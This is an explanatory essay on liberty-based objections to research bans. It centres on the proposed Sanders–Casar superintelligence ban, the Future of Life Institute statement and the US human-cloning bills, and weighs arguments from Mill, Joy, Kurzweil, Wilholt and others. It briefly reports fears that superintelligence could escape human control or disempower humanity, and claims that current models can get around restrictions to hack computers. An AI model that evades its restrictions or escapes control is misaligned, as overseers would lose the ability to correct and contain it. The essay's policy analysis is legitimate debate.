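# Liberty-based objections to banning AI and life-science research

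## The proposed bans and the three kinds of objection

Governments mostly regulate how people do research and what they may do with the results, but legislators or campaigners occasionally propose banning a whole line of research or a whole technology. Human cloning has long been the standard example in the life sciences. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, became another example in 2025 and 2026. Opponents of such bans often appeal to liberty, arguing that people have a right to inquire, to experiment and to run computations on machines they own. Others object, without claiming such a right, that a given ban would do more harm than good or that nobody could enforce it.

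### Three proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. When Sanders announced the plan earlier that month, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

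The bill has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part forbids anyone to build, deploy, possess or fund superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the term covers any system that outperforms people in most domains or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban also covers any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Critics argue that today's leading models already have some of these traits.

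The temporary part is a pause on "advanced" AI. The bill defines advanced systems by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, which the head of a new department would adjust every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause has no set end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

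That department, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, could inspect powerful models before release and order a dangerous system off the internet. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also need to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

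Under Sanders and Casar's bill, company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for violations, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that recklessness would be enough. Other employees would be barred from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

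In November 2026 both versions were still in committee, the Senate's in Commerce, Science and Transportation and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. When the bill was introduced, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances may have improved a little since then. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, as the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the bill, urged her party to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new session. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Casar has also talked of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs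 and builds better AI.

In October 2025, eleven months before the bill, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people had signed by the summer of 2026, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Because the prohibition would end if both conditions were met, it is hard to classify as either a ban or a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense",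 as Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. A reader who doubts that either condition will ever be met will still see it as a ban.

The life-science counterpart is about 25 years older. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult, and members of Congress soon began drafting bills on human cloning. The first to pass either chamber was the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001, which the House approved in July of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Substantive Due Process and a Right to Clone* (2002), a legal analysis for members of Congress, sets out its terms. The bill would have made it unlawful for anyone, public or private, to knowingly clone a human being, attempt to do so, take part in an attempt, or ship or receive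 a cloned embryo or anything derived from one.

The House bill defined cloning to include a genetic copy "at any stage of development". So a scientist who made a cloned embryo to study a disease in a dish (therapeutic cloning) would have broken the same law as a doctor who placed one in a womb to produce a child (reproductive cloning). A competing Senate bill would have outlawed only reproductive cloning and let the medical research continue. The House passed a similar broad ban again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither House bill.

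### What a restriction takes away

Measures called "bans" differ a good deal in what they leave researchers free to do. The House cloning bill is a full criminal prohibition. It makes cloning an offence regardless of who funds it or how carefully researchers do it, and it has no expiry date.

A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary. It may be legally binding, like the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Sanders had already drafted another binding moratorium in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. A moratorium may also be voluntary. In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

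Licensing allows the work, but only after an official gives permission. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill are a form of licensing. A disclosure requirement is less restrictive. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give information about an AI system to a Department of Energy evaluation program before deploying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on extinction risk from AI, welcomes that bill as a foundation for later governance in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

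A government can also decline to fund research. Since 1996 Congress has attached riders to its spending bills that bar the use of certain federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and in 1997 President Clinton barred the use of federal funds for cloning human beings. Neither measure restricted privately funded research, so Clinton also urged privately funded scientists to observe a voluntary moratorium. Someone can believe in a right to do experiments without believing that taxpayers must fund them, so the liberty objection to refusing funding is weaker than the objection to any other tool on this list. Refusing funding would also do little to restrict frontier AI, because companies supply most of the money. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, makes private funding of a forbidden system unlawful too.

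Under limits on publication, scientists can do the research but withhold part of the results. For example, a team might sequence a dangerous pathogen's genome and report its findings without publishing the full sequence. In a 2007 draft report, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed that reviewers examine the most worrying dual-use research (research whose results can be used to help or to harm) before publication. The board's options ranged from adding context to a paper, to deleting details or restricting readership, to not publishing it at all.

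Finally, a law can leave the research alone and forbid only an application. The Senate's narrower cloning bill comes close to this. It would let laboratories make cloned embryos but forbid anyone from using one to start a pregnancy.

Much of the argument over these tools depends on an older distinction between incidental and substantive rules. Incidental rules govern how, when and where scientists work, whatever they are trying to find out. For example, scientists must obtain consent from human subjects, look after laboratory animals and contain dangerous microbes. Substantive rules limit which questions anyone may study. American free-speech law draws a similar distinction. Courts accept reasonable rules on the time and place of a demonstration but are much more suspicious of rules about what the demonstrators may say. Democratic governments have imposed many incidental rules on basic science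 but comparatively few substantive ones, and defenders of free inquiry would like to keep it that way.

The actual bills are harder to classify. The House cloning bill outlawed a technique but left biologists free to study early human development by other means. The AI bill's prohibitions apply to systems, so a mathematician could presumably still publish a paper on how a superintelligence might work. Neither bill formally forbids investigating a question, but some questions can be answered in only one practical way. Nobody can establish exactly what a model ten times larger than any before it will do without training it, so a rule against training it is close to a rule against finding out. Rules that ostensibly affect research only incidentally can have the same effect. A containment standard that no laboratory can afford ends the research as surely as a prohibition would, and a moratorium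 on data centers formally regulates buildings, though its purpose is to slow AI.

### Wrong, unwise or unworkable

Opponents of a ban may object that it is wrong, unwise, or unworkable. The first objection is that a ban would violate a right. The broadest version, the expansive liberty argument, is that freedom of inquiry or action rules out, or nearly rules out, broad bans on research, whatever good they might be expected to do. The prudential objection is that a ban would do more harm than good, even if it violates nobody's rights. The feasibility objection is that the authorities could not enforce a ban, or not for long.

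A person can raise one of these objections to the House cloning bill and reject the other two. A lawyer might think that an infertile couple is entitled to use cloning, citing a line of Supreme Court cases on contraception and procreation, one of which protects "the decision whether to bear or beget a child". She could also believe that cloning has little medical value and that the police could eliminate it within a year. Her argument does not depend on how many medical discoveries the bill would prevent, so to change her mind, an opponent would have to argue about the scope of the right or show that cloning injures someone else, such as the child.

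A cell biologist may believe that nobody has a right to clone a person and still oppose the bill because it would stop laboratories from making embryos for medical research. He would vote for the Senate alternative. His objection depends on how promising the research is, whether other sources of cells would serve as well, and how likely embryos made for research are to be implanted in a womb. A bioethicist who finds all human cloning repugnant and wants it to end may expect the bill only to move the work abroad. She needs to know how many countries permit cloning, what the equipment costs, whether an inspector can tell what a private laboratory is doing, and how well earlier prohibitions have held.

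The three positions overlap to some extent. A law that nobody can enforce is often unwise, because it burdens law-abiding people and stops no one else. Still, a partly effective ban might be worth having if it delayed a catastrophe by ten years. If a ban would work only with intrusive surveillance, doubts about enforcement can also lead an opponent to object on grounds of liberty.

One practical test of an objection is what change to the bill would win the opponent over. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", which suggests he could support a better bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would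 back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A verified treaty would presumably remove his reservation, which is about coordination. Neither man claims a right to build superintelligence.

The critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is more mixed. It objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it, which a careful redraft would fix. It also objects that the bill outlaws systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and no redraft could satisfy that objection without abandoning a preventive ban.

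### Danger and moral objection

Supporters of bans have different reasons, and each calls for a different liberty-based reply. Some supporters fear danger to others. Sanders and Casar want to outlaw superintelligence because they think it could kill enormous numbers of people or escape human control. The computer scientist Bill Joy had similar fears in 2000 when he called for the "relinquishment" of whole lines of research. Others object morally to the research itself. Many opponents of therapeutic cloning hold that destroying a human embryo is wrong even if the work endangers no one else and cures a disease.

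Most defenders of liberty accept that the state may restrain people who endanger others. Many of them rely on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits coercion only for that purpose. To oppose a ban based on danger, they therefore have to argue about facts and thresholds: how probable the harm is, how directly it follows from the research, and whether a milder rule would prevent it. They can oppose a ban based on moral objection more simply, by denying that disapproval justifies coercion. But that reply does not answer someone who believes that personhood begins at conception and therefore thinks embryo research kills somebody. On that view, the embryo is one of the "others" whom Mill's principle protects, and the dispute is then about the embryo's status, which a theory of liberty alone can do little to settle.

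The motive for a ban also determines which of the milder tools could serve as a compromise. If the worry is misuse, a government can try to control the dangerous application and allow the research to continue, but this offers nothing to people who object to the research itself. The Senate cloning bill, for example, could satisfy those who feared the birth of damaged or stigmatized children, but it did not address the objection to destroying embryos.

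Real proposals often combine the two motives, or add others. Critics of reproductive cloning worry about the child's health, but also object morally that copying a person is not reproduction at all. The Statement on Superintelligence is mainly about danger, yet its preamble lists losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity alongside extinction, so its supporters also appeal to liberty. It demands public buy-in as well, so even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stand until the public consented. A follower of Mill could accept the safety condition but reject the consent condition, because a majority's reluctance is not in itself a harm to anyone. Sanders, who says that the American people and people throughout the world must determine the future of the technology, would answer that a change of this size needs permission from those who will have to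 live with it.

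## The argument that liberty rules out broad bans on research

By 2001, opponents of research bans had worked out most of their present arguments from liberty in reply to one magazine essay, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (Wired, 2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Several of those who replied held less absolute views than their rhetoric suggests, as do most people who make the same case about AI today.

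### Joy's essay and the replies

Joy contrasted the new technologies with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities. He expected them to require neither, so that a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a tiny robot might also keep copying itself after its maker lost control of it.

Joy considered two other responses. Humanity could spread into space, but most people would stay behind, and the emigrants might take their problems with them. Engineers could build defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but a shield that powerful might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which he described as limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

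Joy expected objections and agreed that open access to knowledge was a fundamental value. He also conceded that checking compliance on the necessary scale would take away some of people's privacy and freedom of action, but he thought a clear danger of extinction justified this. As precedents he cited the treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), but these are narrower than his proposal, which was to intervene before anyone had the knowledge. The 1972 treaty forbids states to develop or stockpile germs as weapons but leaves microbiologists free to study the same germs for peaceful purposes.

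Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed about the dangers, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology is where the general trend toward smaller devices leads, and that many unconnected projects contribute to it, so there is no central program to shut down. He also warned that if responsible scientists abandoned the field, they would leave it to terrorists and others working underground. Stopping the research, he added, would mean telling cancer patients that society had canceled their treatments because the same techniques might one day be misused.

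Kurzweil has also described broad relinquishment as essentially totalitarian, which sounds like a claim about rights, but he accepted a good deal of restriction. He endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own replication code. In the design he preferred, a device would have to fetch the code from a secure central server. He also accepted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He and Joy both wanted some limits but disagreed about where to set them, which he described as a disagreement about "the granularity of relinquishment".

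Max More, a philosopher who led a transhumanist think tank, went further in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". Much of his case concerns consequences, since billions of people are ill, hungry or growing old, and the technologies that Joy feared might save them. But More also wrote that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's chances of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge. This implies that a ban could work as intended and still be wrong, so his objection was not only about consequences. He still saw a place for giving up "inherently dangerous means" where a safer route exists, provided that developers do so voluntarily.

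George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy from the political right, arguing in The American Spectator in 2001 that his fears would give the left a new rationale for government control of technology and markets. Another reply, MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), called it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of research. If logic can't anticipate those effects, confident predictions of cures are as doubtful as confident predictions of doom.

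### The case against an AI ban

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence in an op-ed for The Dispatch in December 2025. According to ITIF's summary, he argued that a ban would break with an American tradition of protecting "the freedom to think and innovate". He would have the government audit high-risk systems and monitor incidents rather than outlaw "the advancement of knowledge itself".

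Castro also argued that calls for a ban rest on speculation, because today's systems are tools and not autonomous threats. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill nine months later, they said that current models could get around restrictions to hack into computers and could automate AI research, as Reason noted. If they are right, a factual premise of Castro's argument is wrong, but his claim about the freedom to think is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the systems are.

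Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, made a related argument to a House subcommittee in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*. He said that knowledge comes from a decentralized process of testing and retesting, which AI could speed up as the printing press did. He named three freedoms that support the use of AI: freedom to code, academic freedom and freedom of inquiry. His main fear was that a regulatory panic would let a few people decide "what speech, ideas, and even questions are permitted" in the name of safety. He was speaking about regulation in general, and a ban would presumably worry him more.

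Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has written against AI controls for years. He argues that policymakers are on course to replace a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with a "very real" one, authoritarian government control of computation and science. In R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman apply this argument to the Sanders–Casar bill, which they describe as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech.

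Some of those who want superintelligence built do not rely on a right to do research. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a field, has heard calls to stop since Joy's essay appeared. He recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a prominent advocate of halting AI development, visited his company in 2000 to suggest that it might stop. Goertzel still wants to go faster, and he argued for decentralized acceleration in a debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) makes the least conditional statement. It calls creating superintelligent "mind children" humanity's cosmic duty, and concludes that people who share this belief must oppose any ban. That will not persuade anyone who does not feel the duty, whereas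 even a person with no interest in superintelligence could be asked to respect a right to do research.

Bayertz (2006), in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom*, observed that people usually take such a right for granted without explaining its basis, and that the classic arguments for it each assume a different idea of what the freedom is. Wilholt (2012), in *Forschungsfreiheit*, blamed the stalemate in public debate on the same failure to give reasons. The writers above draw on four arguments, often using more than one in the same paragraph, but some of these arguments support much stronger claims than others.

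### Inquiry as an extension of thought

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* quotes Castro's description of AI as "knowledge applied through computation". The description matters because of an argument about freedom of thought. If the state may not police thought, and inquiry is only thought carried on with instruments, then the state may not police inquiry either.

The premise about instruments is plausible in easy cases. A mathematician does not lose her freedom of thought when she picks up a pencil, and a program that checks her proof helps her think in much the same way, only faster. Computing seems closer to thinking than laboratory work does, which is one reason this argument is more popular with programmers than with virologists.

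The philosopher Hans Jonas explained in 1976 why the argument does not cover everything scientists do. He held that thought deserves unconditional freedom because thinking does nothing to anyone else. Natural philosophers could claim the same protection for their inquiries as long as they mainly observed and reasoned. But a modern experiment is an action, such as infecting an animal, releasing an organism or giving a volunteer a drug, and the people who carry it out are answerable for it as they would be for any other action. Committed defenders of academic independence often agree. Freie Universität Berlin, for example, holds that research cannot reach significant truths without freedom from external influence, but adds that discovering the truth "does not justify any and all means".

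A defender of the argument can reply that speech is an action too. It can ruin reputations and start riots, yet free societies protect most of it, so they cannot be protecting it only because it is harmless. This is a good reply, but it does not extend to laboratory research. Most speech affects the world through listeners, who can doubt it, answer it or ignore it, but people have no such choice about an escaped virus.

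Training an AI model falls between the two. The training itself is calculation, and a model that only answers questions has effects only through what its readers do. A model that runs as an agent and sends commands to other computers has effects without anyone having to be persuaded. So the argument from thought protects a chatbot more than an autonomous agent, even if the same company trained both in the same way.

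The argument does establish a strong right to argue for scientific claims. *Wissenschaftsfreiheit, Moralische Kritik und die Kosten des Irrtums*, a recent German article, defends a demanding version, on which only evidence counts in a debate about whether a scientific claim is true, and a claim's failure to fit our moral ideals is never evidence against it. On that view, a government may not forbid a biologist to argue that cloning is safe, or a computer scientist to argue that superintelligence would be benign. It does not follow that either may run any experiment that would settle the question. If only one experiment could settle it, the lost knowledge is a reason against banning that experiment, but other reasons can outweigh it, whereas they could not justify punishing someone for an opinion.

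### Minds, property and willing partners

A second argument is based on ownership and consent. People own their bodies, their minds and whatever property they have fairly acquired. They may use these as they please, alone or with others who agree, as long as they do not violate the same rights of others. A researcher who uses her own equipment, with colleagues and subjects who have all consented, violates nobody's rights. The state therefore has no right to stop her, even if her research is pointless.

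If the premises hold, people have a right to do the research, and a majority may not override that right because it finds the research repugnant or useless. The argument is strongest against a ban that rests on disapproval alone. It also explains why many people who would never want to clone themselves or fine-tune a model at home are still uneasy about sending someone to prison for it.

The argument is weakest in its condition that everyone else's rights be respected. A cloned child did not consent to the cloning, though defenders reply that the child would not otherwise exist, so cloning can hardly have made the child worse off. A virologist's neighbors have not consented to the risk of a leak. More is entitled to find mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and to take great risks with his own life, but if Joy's forecasts were correct, his choice would also impose those risks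 on people who consider survival adequate.

Libertarian philosophers have recognized this difficulty. Robert Nozick, probably the best known of them, argued in 1974 that a community may prohibit some activities that risk harming others, provided that it compensates the people whom the prohibition disadvantages. His position allows more restrictions than the view that owners may do as they like until they have actually hurt somebody. Any theory of liberty, including Mill's harm principle, needs a standard for how much risk justifies a prohibition, and the argument from ownership does not provide one.

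### Flourishing, and the patients who are waiting

Kurzweil's question about cancer patients is about people whom the other arguments leave out. Discovery and invention are part of a good life, both for those who make discoveries and for those who learn of them. In medicine they also save lives, so a ban on a promising line of biomedical research leaves some people to die who would have lived, by stopping others from helping them. More describes aging and death as a "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time, which people tolerate only because they are used to it.

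The obvious objection is that if patients had a right to research that might cure them, a government would violate that right every time it declined to pay for a trial, and few libertarians want to say that. In a 1969 essay on human experimentation, Jonas argued more generally that society must avoid ruin, but that further medical progress is an optional goal and no particular pace of progress is sacred.

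A better version of the argument rests on the difference between declining to help and preventing help. Suppose a man is drowning and a stranger is about to throw him a rope. I may have no duty to supply a rope, but I wrong the drowning man if I hold the stranger back. A criminal ban on therapeutic cloning prevents help in the same way, while a refusal to fund it only declines to help. I think this is the strongest argument from liberty in the life sciences, because the person with the complaint is the patient rather than the scientist.

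The patient's case still differs from the drowning man's in two ways. The rope is known to be there, while a line of research may lead to no treatment, or may produce one more slowly than another line would. The example also assumes that throwing the rope endangers nobody. If the stranger had to drive through a crowd to reach the water, we would have to know how large the crowd was and how likely the rescue was. The argument therefore establishes a weighty interest, but how weighty depends on how promising the research is and what the alternatives are. The argument is weaker when the research threatens other people's lives.

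The same arguments on both sides apply to AI. Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* points out that a system able to design a deadly virus might also develop a vaccine against it, so a ban on such systems would prevent both. A supporter of the ban can accept this and reply that the system might also kill the patients it would help.

Wilholt's work supports treating the value of research as an interest of this kind. In *Die Freiheit der Forschung*, he denies that knowledge is a value in itself. He argues that freedom of research is important because it serves other goods, and that a society should never give it up lightly. One reason, which Wilholt (2010) calls the epistemological argument in *Scientific freedom*, is that a collective search for knowledge is more efficient when researchers are free to organize it. Nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, and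 scientists who choose for themselves will try more approaches than a ministry would. This is a good argument against central planning but a weaker one against a narrow ban, which rules out one approach and leaves researchers free to try the rest.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued that freedom of inquiry can conflict with the freedom it is supposed to serve. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi, 2012) explains that Kitcher read Mill as defending free expression mainly so that people could pursue their own version of the good life. Kitcher argued that in some fields, political pressures and biases in how people weigh evidence push research toward conclusions that threaten this freedom for others. His main example was research into whether disadvantaged groups are naturally less able. He concluded that nobody has a right to pursue such inquiries regardless of their effects. But he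 did not want the state to ban them, partly because a ban would make martyrs of the researchers and suggest that the authorities had something to hide.

### Research and the dispersal of power

Lukianoff and Thierer worry mainly about what a government would do with the authority to enforce a ban. They start from the premise that knowledge and computing are sources of power, which free research spreads among many people and institutions. A government that can decide what anyone may investigate or compute can also influence what citizens know and what they can do without its permission. They conclude that control over research endangers every other freedom, even if the government's original purpose was good.

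*Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) explains that Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, saw the self-governing community of scientists as a model for a free society, and that he had the fate of science in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in mind. Wilholt reconstructs a more modest version of the liberty argument for use in democracies. In this version, citizens need scientific knowledge to form sensible political preferences, so that knowledge should come from people who are independent of the major political powers. Citizens would find it difficult to hold a government to account for its policy on a disease if the government decided who was allowed to study the disease.

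AI's defenders have recent examples to cite. The Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, accepts that the government could reasonably have declined to buy from Anthropic, but he was alarmed by the threat to destroy a private business that would not sell on the government's terms. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company blocked access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had given no public explanation. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) concludes from the Pentagon dispute that handing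 control of AI to the government would be dangerous, and that developers should instead build respect for liberty into the models.

These episodes show that officials will use whatever leverage they have. But they happened under existing government powers, without any ban on AI research, so rejecting a ban would not prevent the next one. Officials also had discretion in these episodes, and a ban need not give them much. If a statute forbade everyone, including the government, to build a certain kind of system, officials would have fewer favors to grant than under a licensing scheme. The argument from power therefore counts most against the Sanders–Casar bill's charters, case-by-case approvals and adjustable compute threshold. It counts less against the bill's permanent prohibition, although someone must decide which systems that covers, and the surveillance needed to enforce it could also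 give officials power.

A more basic difficulty is that dispersing power is not always good for freedom. Joy feared this when he wrote of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Widespread printing presses make tyranny harder, but if every town had a pathogen laboratory, governments would probably take emergency powers after the first outbreak. Others doubt that AI disperses power at all. Compact's *The AI apocalypse is already here* defends Americans' mistrust of AI as a sign that they still love liberty, arguing that widespread use of the technology is incompatible with a free society. Whether free research protects liberty therefore depends on what the research produces and who controls it.

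### From individuals to companies

Most of the examples in this debate are individuals, such as the curious scientist, the programmer at home, or the couple who want a child, but the main target of an AI ban is a company with data centers worth billions of dollars. Thierer and Thielman cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, which would be one of the largest private building programs since the railroads.

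The Sanders–Casar pause would hardly ever stop an individual from training a model from scratch, because its threshold is 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a hobbyist who owned one would need about 800 years to reach the threshold. But the pause also has a rule against fine-tuning, and a person can fine-tune a downloaded model with modest equipment. The argument about individuals and their own machines is a fair objection to that rule.

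Defenders of the liberty argument can extend it to companies by saying that a firm is only people acting together, and that nobody loses rights by cooperating. If one person may train a model, a thousand people may pool their savings and train a larger one. But the law also gives shareholders in the usual business corporation limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If the company causes damage beyond its assets, the victims or the public bear the rest. The owners are therefore risking more than their own property, and the state that granted the protection has some claim to set conditions on it.

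The argument from thought applies even less well to companies, which have no minds for the state to police. Their scientists do have minds, but they mostly work on what their employer chooses, and a ban on one of its products leaves them free to think and publish. Expensive research has also seldom been as independent as the work a scholar can do in a study. Wilholt (2006), in *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research*, gives the example of space science, whose researchers have often had to adapt their agenda to shifting political targets because they cannot work without rockets. In frontier AI, the targets are commercial rather than political.

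Patients' interests support corporate research as much as university research, since someone who needs a drug does not care which kind of institution discovers it. This may be why companies and their allies talk so much about medicine.

The argument about power can also apply to companies. Polanyi warned about economic influence on science as well as state control, and Hartl thinks a more moderate form of the warning deserves to be taken seriously. The security technologist Bruce Schneier considers the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. Lukianoff, too, does not want a few existing companies to dominate AI, and he predicts that heavy regulation would entrench them. That may well be true of licensing, which only large firms can afford. But a ban on the largest training runs would do the opposite, because it would restrain the leading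 companies first.

### What the defenders would let a state forbid

None of these writers defends a private right to build a nuclear or biological weapon, and several explicitly accept similar restrictions. Kurzweil accepts a ban on some self-replicating devices. Thierer, summarizing his 2023 study of global AI governance, says treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons, though he thinks bans or pauses on AI development are largely futile. The Persuasion article favors a clear international statement that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable.

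A defender of liberty who accepts a ban on developing such weapons cannot also hold that freedom of research is absolute, because developing a weapon consists largely of research. Even if the weapon itself is classed as an application, the ban restricts the research behind it. The physicists at Los Alamos were solving open problems, and when a biologist finds that a mutation makes a virus more contagious, the same experiment produces both the finding and a more dangerous virus.

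A more defensible distinction separates things with one main use from things with many. A nerve-gas shell is good for very little except killing people, so banning it sacrifices almost no knowledge, medicine or legitimate trade. AI is useful for nearly everything. This gives Kurzweil and Thierer a principled reason to treat the two differently, and it explains why they object to *broad* bans in particular. But on this account, broad bans are objectionable because of how much they sacrifice, and a large enough danger could justify a large sacrifice. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill believe the danger is that large, and they would add that a system able to disempower humanity is dangerous whatever its owner intends.

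For most of its holders, then, the expansive argument is a presumption of liberty, under which whoever wants to restrict research has to justify the restriction. Such a presumption can be demanding. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool proposed rules for electronic communication, including that enforcement should come after the fact and that regulation should be a last resort. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* would apply the same rules to AI, and few preventive bans could satisfy them. Wilholt, by contrast, writes that an appeal to scientific freedom should begin a public debate, never end it.

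In 1977, critics were trying to stop research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The philosopher Carl Cohen did not think that freedom of inquiry was absolute, but in "When may research be stopped?" he asked the critics to state the general principle behind their prohibition and consider what else it would prohibit. A rule against any research whose results someone might misuse, for instance, would end most of science. Sanders and Casar's bill has a similar problem because it defines a forbidden "precursor" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and almost any advance in computing could. A rule against building systems that have demonstrated a specified dangerous capability would pass Cohen's test much more easily, but the system would already exist by the time anyone had demonstrated the capability.

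## The case that liberty does not cover catastrophic risk to others

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can offer Cohen the general principle he asked for, which is that nobody is free to gamble with other people's lives. They take this principle from the same liberal tradition as their opponents. If a line of research is such a gamble, stopping it takes away no freedom that the researchers were entitled to, and it protects everyone else's freedom.

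### From harm to the risk of harm

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a member against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. Neither the person's own good nor other people's disapproval is a sufficient reason. Mill also defended the presumption of liberty, under which someone who only wants to be left alone does not have to justify it.

Mill, whom opponents of research bans usually cite in their support, thought the state could act before anyone was hurt. He wrote that "a definite risk of damage" to a person or to the public takes a case "out of the province of liberty". Supporters of bans start from this principle and argue that it is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, and that some research does so. They conclude that a state that forbids the research is using its power for the one purpose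 Mill allowed.

The philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so nobody is harmed. Most people would still think the player had violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of amusement could excuse him, a bystander could use force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterward. The example should worry anyone who bases freedom of research on ownership and consent, because owning the revolver gives the player no right over the sleeper's body, and many libertarians count threats of force as aggression, as they do force itself.

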